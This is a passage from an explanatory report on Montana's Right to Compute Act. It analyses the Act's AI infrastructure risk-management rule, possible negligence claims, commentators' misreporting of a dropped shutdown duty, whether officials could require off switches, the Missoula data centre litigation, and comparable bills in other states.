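4. The injury is of the kind that the statute was meant to prevent.
5. The legislature intended the statute to regulate people or organisations like the defendant.

No Montana court seems to have applied this test to the infrastructure rule, so any account of how it would work is inference. The fifth condition looks easy to meet if a city counts as a deployer, because the rule regulates deployers. The fourth is also promising, because the Act's preamble mentions risks to public health and safety, and illness from badly treated water is clearly one.

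The other conditions are harder to meet. To show a violation, the resident would have to prove that the dosing system is critical, that the city had taken too long to write a policy, and that no federal plan counted in its place. The rule also does not name a class of people it protects. The people who drink a plant's water are an obvious candidate, but the Act refers only to protecting "the public", which a court might find not specific enough. A judge might also see the claim as an attempt to avoid the lack of a right to sue.

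If negligence per se fails, the resident could offer the lack of a policy as ordinary evidence of negligence, which a jury may weigh but does not have to accept. The Montana Supreme Court has cited *Stepanek v. Kober Construction* (1981) for the principle that a breach of federal workplace safety regulations is evidence of negligence. Nothing in the Act prevents a resident from using the NIST framework as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

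Causation would probably be the greatest obstacle under either approach. The resident would have to show that a policy would have prevented the illness, but the rule only requires the city to develop one. The city could argue that it could have complied fully by writing a policy it never used, and the water would have contained the same dose. A resident with a specific complaint, such as a failure to test the system with a faulty sensor, would have a stronger case but would hardly need the rule to make it.

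A policy could also help a resident who sues. If the city had promised to test its sensors every month and then stopped, the resident could use the policy to show that the city knew about the danger. Lawyers may therefore advise operators to promise very little, although a policy that is too vague may not be "reasonable".

No policy written under the rule seems to be public, nor does any official request for a policy or lawsuit about one. This is only weak evidence that operators are ignoring the rule, because they can lawfully keep their policies private.

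## Is the rule a real safeguard, and how does it fit with the right to compute?

Commentators have no public policies to examine, so they judge the rule by its wording, and several described the wrong version of the bill. Supporters of the Act cite the rule as evidence that Montana still regulates dangerous uses of AI, while critics object that nobody enforces it. The rule also raises a legal question because the same Act makes it harder for officials to impose other duties.

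### What supporters and critics think of it

Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* describes the movement behind the Act as a "libertarian-oriented backlash" against limits on AI. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supports the right to compute, says the Act is not hands-off. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), he points out that the state can still punish fraud and harassment, and that the Act "requires documented risk management tied to national standards" for critical infrastructure. He also praises the rule for relying on outside frameworks, which can change as practice improves, instead of writing fixed technical requirements into a statute.

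Barkley is right that the Act is not entirely hands-off, but he makes the rule sound stronger than it is. He writes that operators must "maintain" a policy that "references" recognised standards, whereas the Act only requires them to develop one that considers a framework. He is also right about flexibility, since NIST can improve its guidance without waiting for Montana's legislature. But the public benefits only if operators then update their policies, which the rule does not require.

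MultiState calls the rule a "pretty narrow safety requirement", comparing it with the much broader bills on algorithmic discrimination that other states were considering. A narrow rule can still be good if it is demanding where it applies, but Montana's requires little of the operators it covers. It is also hard to tell which operators those are, because the phrase "consequential decision" is undefined.

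In the harshest review, *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* on the technology site Tech Report, Zhukova (2025) calls the Act "half-baked" because it creates no oversight body and no penalties. She expects that people will have to settle disputes through slow lawsuits. Barkley's general answer to such criticism is that existing law already prohibits almost all harmful uses of AI. That answer works better for fraud than for a water plant, where the main danger is an accident. Liability gives operators some reason to be careful, but Zhukova has the better argument here because liability applies only after an accident and does not help an inspector find plants without a plan beforehand.

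No AI safety group or legal scholar seems to have published a detailed assessment of the rule. Kendall Cotton of the Frontier Institute discussed the Act with Frazier on a podcast, but the episode's published description does not mention infrastructure, and neither does Appleseed AI's long essay praising the Act. The favourable comments on the rule therefore come mostly from Barkley and a colleague, who are campaigning for similar laws elsewhere.

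### Reports of a shutdown duty that never became law

Zhukova also makes a serious mistake in the article by stating that the Act requires a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews of the risk management policy. The Senate committee had removed both duties almost nine months before the article appeared, and the article links to the enacted law.

Other writers made similar mistakes. westernmt.news' report on the signing, *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, listed a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual reviews among the new law's safeguards. Lee and Castro (2025), in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, wrote that AI-controlled infrastructure must have mechanisms for people to take over in an emergency. Their article is from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes most state regulation of AI.

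Barkley and his colleague Bryce Chinault were vaguer in an article for the State Policy Network, which links conservative and free-market think tanks. They wrote that the leading right to compute laws pair freedom with focused rules for infrastructure, "often through risk management policies and human oversight requirements", and that Montana's law "does exactly this". Montana's law requires a risk management policy but not human oversight.

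The outdated short title that LegiScan still displays probably caused some of the confusion. But it does not mention annual reviews, so writers who reported them must have used the introduced bill or a summary of it. The correct information was available early, because MultiState reported the removal of the shutdown duty within about a week of the signing.

These mistakes affect both the praise and the criticism. Zhukova asks what would happen if an operator ignored the shutdown requirement and an accident followed, but the enacted rule has no such requirement. Her complaint about penalties still holds, because the rule has none of those either. The mistakes weaken the praise more, because a reader of westernmt.news would reasonably believe that the AI running a Montana dam must have an off switch, and would think the public better protected than it is.

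### Why the rule passes the Act's own test

The Act's text connects the infrastructure provisions to the right to compute, although the subjects differ and Lee and Castro call the provisions "unrelated" to that right. The right, now in the Montana Legislature's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025), applies to laws as well as to the actions of officials. An operator who did not want to write a policy could therefore argue that the infrastructure rule itself violates the right.

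The argument that the rule violates the right to compute would almost certainly fail. A duty to write a policy does not stop anyone from using AI, so it may not be a restriction at all. Even if it is, the state would not have to persuade a judge that its aim is important enough, because the first compelling interest the Act lists is ensuring that an AI-controlled facility "develops a risk management policy". The rule is also closely tailored to that aim, since it requires only the policy. And a court would be reluctant to let one section of an Act cancel another that the legislature passed at the same time.

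The first listed interest is broader than the rule in one respect. In the Montana Legislature's definitions, it refers to a facility controlled by "an artificial intelligence system", without the word "critical". Lawmakers could therefore extend the duty to systems the rule now excludes, such as a cybersecurity tool that can disconnect a power plant's controls, and still rely on that interest.

### Could officials require an off switch?

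It is harder to say whether officials could require more than a policy. Suppose a state agency wants every water plant that uses AI for dosing to have a switch that returns control of the pumps to staff. The agency would first need authority from another law, and even then a private company that owned a plant could challenge the requirement under the Act.

The agency's simplest defence would be that the company may use its AI as before and only needs a way to stop it. The company would reply that the Act defines government actions to include conditions and permits, and that the cost of keeping manual controls ready could make the AI not worth using. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

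If the court treated the switch as a restriction, the agency could not rely on the first listed interest, which covers only developing a policy. But the Montana Legislature introduced the list with "includes but is not limited to", so the agency could cite another interest, such as preventing mass poisoning, which a judge would almost certainly consider important.

The agency would have more trouble showing that less restrictive means could not achieve the same result. The company would argue that the legislature considered a shutdown duty and replaced it with a written policy, so the policy must be the less restrictive means. The agency could answer that a written policy cannot by itself shut down equipment, and that the legislature's decision to drop the duty for every facility does not bar the agency from requiring a shutdown switch where one is needed.

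The result would probably depend on the evidence and the drafting. The agency would have a much stronger case if tests showed that staff could not regain control of the pumps in time, if the requirement covered only systems that could injure people, and if each operator could choose how to build the switch. Such a requirement would have a reasonable chance of surviving. A ban on AI in water plants probably would not, because the company could argue that requiring a switch is a milder alternative.

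The agency could even quote Barkley and Chinault, who support the Act and write that lawmakers can require "human override mechanisms" for especially sensitive systems "without undermining the broader right". Their opinion does not bind a court, but it would make it harder to argue that requiring an off switch undermines the right to compute.

A city that wanted to require a switch at a private refinery would face the same test, and it would also need the legal power to regulate the refinery. At its own water plant, the city could simply tell its water department to install a switch, because the Act protects private ownership and use.

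The legislature has the most freedom. It meets every two years, next in 2027, and could restore the shutdown duty by amending the Act with an ordinary majority. Appleseed AI argues that the Act forces the legislature itself to justify restrictions with evidence, and the text supports this, because "government entity" includes the state and every branch of it. But one legislature generally cannot bind the next with an ordinary statute. A later legislature could exempt a new law from the test, or add the shutdown duty's purpose to the list of compelling interests. Even if it did neither, a court would normally apply a later, more specific law over an earlier, general one.

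The legislature would lose this freedom if the courts agreed with the Act's findings that Montana's constitution itself protects computing, and applied a test as strict as the Act's. Lawmakers could not then remove the protection by statute. But the courts decide for themselves what the constitution means and do not have to agree with the findings. For now, the Act restrains the legislature mainly by making new restrictions politically awkward.

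### The right to compute in practice

The right to compute has already affected local government, mostly in disputes over data centres. *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports that after Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's voters for any such project. Officials were unsure whether they could legally regulate the development, and Mark Morse, who chairs the county commission, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

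*Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that the county's lawyers also questioned the petition because of *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a Montana Supreme Court decision against a citizens' initiative on wind farms. Despite the Act, Missoula County imposed a one-year moratorium in July 2026 on building or expanding data centres. The county justified it as an emergency measure, citing noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use.

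The city of Missoula went further and now faces a lawsuit under the Act. Its old zoning rules allowed a data centre that took up less than half of a building, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). CubCloud AI, a local company, complied because its computing equipment used about 20 percent of its space. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the city council closed what staff called a "loophole" by broadening the definition of a data centre. The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, regardless of floor area.

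CubCloud sued on 4 November 2026. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank, represents it through the Big Sky Legal Project, whose page is on the Frontier Institute's website. The company argues that the ordinance, which prevents it from expanding, serves no compelling interest and is not narrowly tailored. In *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, Fairbanks (2026) quotes Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute as saying that the city "considers them the wrong type of business" and that its "blanket restrictions" are too broad to be a response to noise, light or pollution.

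City attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the ordinance if CubCloud served the lawsuit. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no report of a ruling or a formal response from the city.

The case could also affect infrastructure, because the court may have to explain how much evidence the Act's test requires. If Missoula has to show that businesses like CubCloud actually cause harm, an agency that wants to require off switches will need similar evidence about each kind of AI system. The city also has an advantage that the agency would not, because the Act already lists preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest.

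### How other states have changed the rule

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers, adopted its own version of the Act in August 2025. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* calls Montana's law "nearly identical" to the model. That description fits the core right, but ALEC's model *Right to Compute Act* (2025) omits the infrastructure rule. The model keeps the four compelling interests, including the one about risk management policies. A state that adopted the model could therefore justify requiring such policies, but no operator would have to write one until the state passed another law.

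New Hampshire's House Bill 1124 makes the same change. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* says the bill builds on ALEC's model, though the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) also bases the right on the state constitution's protection of privacy. The House passed the bill in March 2026 after a committee approved it 15 to 0. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, which ended its chances for that session. Cornerstone Action's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 in favour.

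New Hampshire had earlier considered CACR 6, a constitutional amendment that, unlike Montana's statute, would have bound later legislatures. The New Hampshire House rejected it.

Ohio's House Bill 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, keeps and strengthens the infrastructure rule. The table compares the rule in the House committee's amended version of the bill with the other texts.

| Matter | Montana | ALEC model and New Hampshire HB 1124 | Ohio HB 392 |
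|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on operators | Develop a policy | None | Implement a policy |
| Timing | After deployment | None | Before deployment or within a reasonable period after it |
| Use of a recognised framework | Policy must consider one | None | Policy must conform to one |
| Federal requirements | A federal plan counts as compliance | None | Policy must also conform to applicable federal regulations |
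| AI systems covered | "Critical" systems that control a facility | None | Any system that controls a facility, with a few exceptions |
| Related compelling interest | Ensuring that a facility develops a policy | Same as Montana | Ensuring that facilities operate continuously and reliably |

Ohio's version avoids several of the problems with Montana's. It would cover an AI system that controls a dam's gates, unless an exception applied, because it does not use the phrase "consequential decision". Its two exceptions are narrower. One covers systems that can do only "nonexecutive tasks of a procedural or preparatory nature" or carry out decisions a person has already made, and the other covers tools that are exclusively for cybersecurity. An operator also could not substitute an old federal plan for a policy about its AI.

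The bill's compelling interest in reliable infrastructure would also make an off switch easier to defend, because an agency could argue that a plant needs manual controls to keep running when its AI fails. The bill expressly exempts the General Assembly from its restrictions, which avoids the question of whether the legislature has tried to bind itself.

The requirement to "conform" may be weaker than it sounds, because the NIST framework sets no fixed standard. The Ohio bill also repeats Montana's misprint of ISO/IEC 42001, and it does not name a regulator for the duty or set a penalty.

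The committee approved the amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page still showed no vote by the full House in August. If the bill does not pass both chambers before the two-year legislative term ends on 31 December, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Bills in three other states have made less progress. South Carolina's H. 4657 would require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure, as Montana does, but Barkley and Chinault list it only as introduced. Gizmodo mentions a South Dakota proposal but doesn't describe any infrastructure duty. Idaho's Senate Bill 1067 would have gone further than Montana's Act in protecting AI by barring state and local laws that disrupt its development or use. Lee and Castro mention no infrastructure duty in that bill,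 which stalled in a Senate committee in February 2025.
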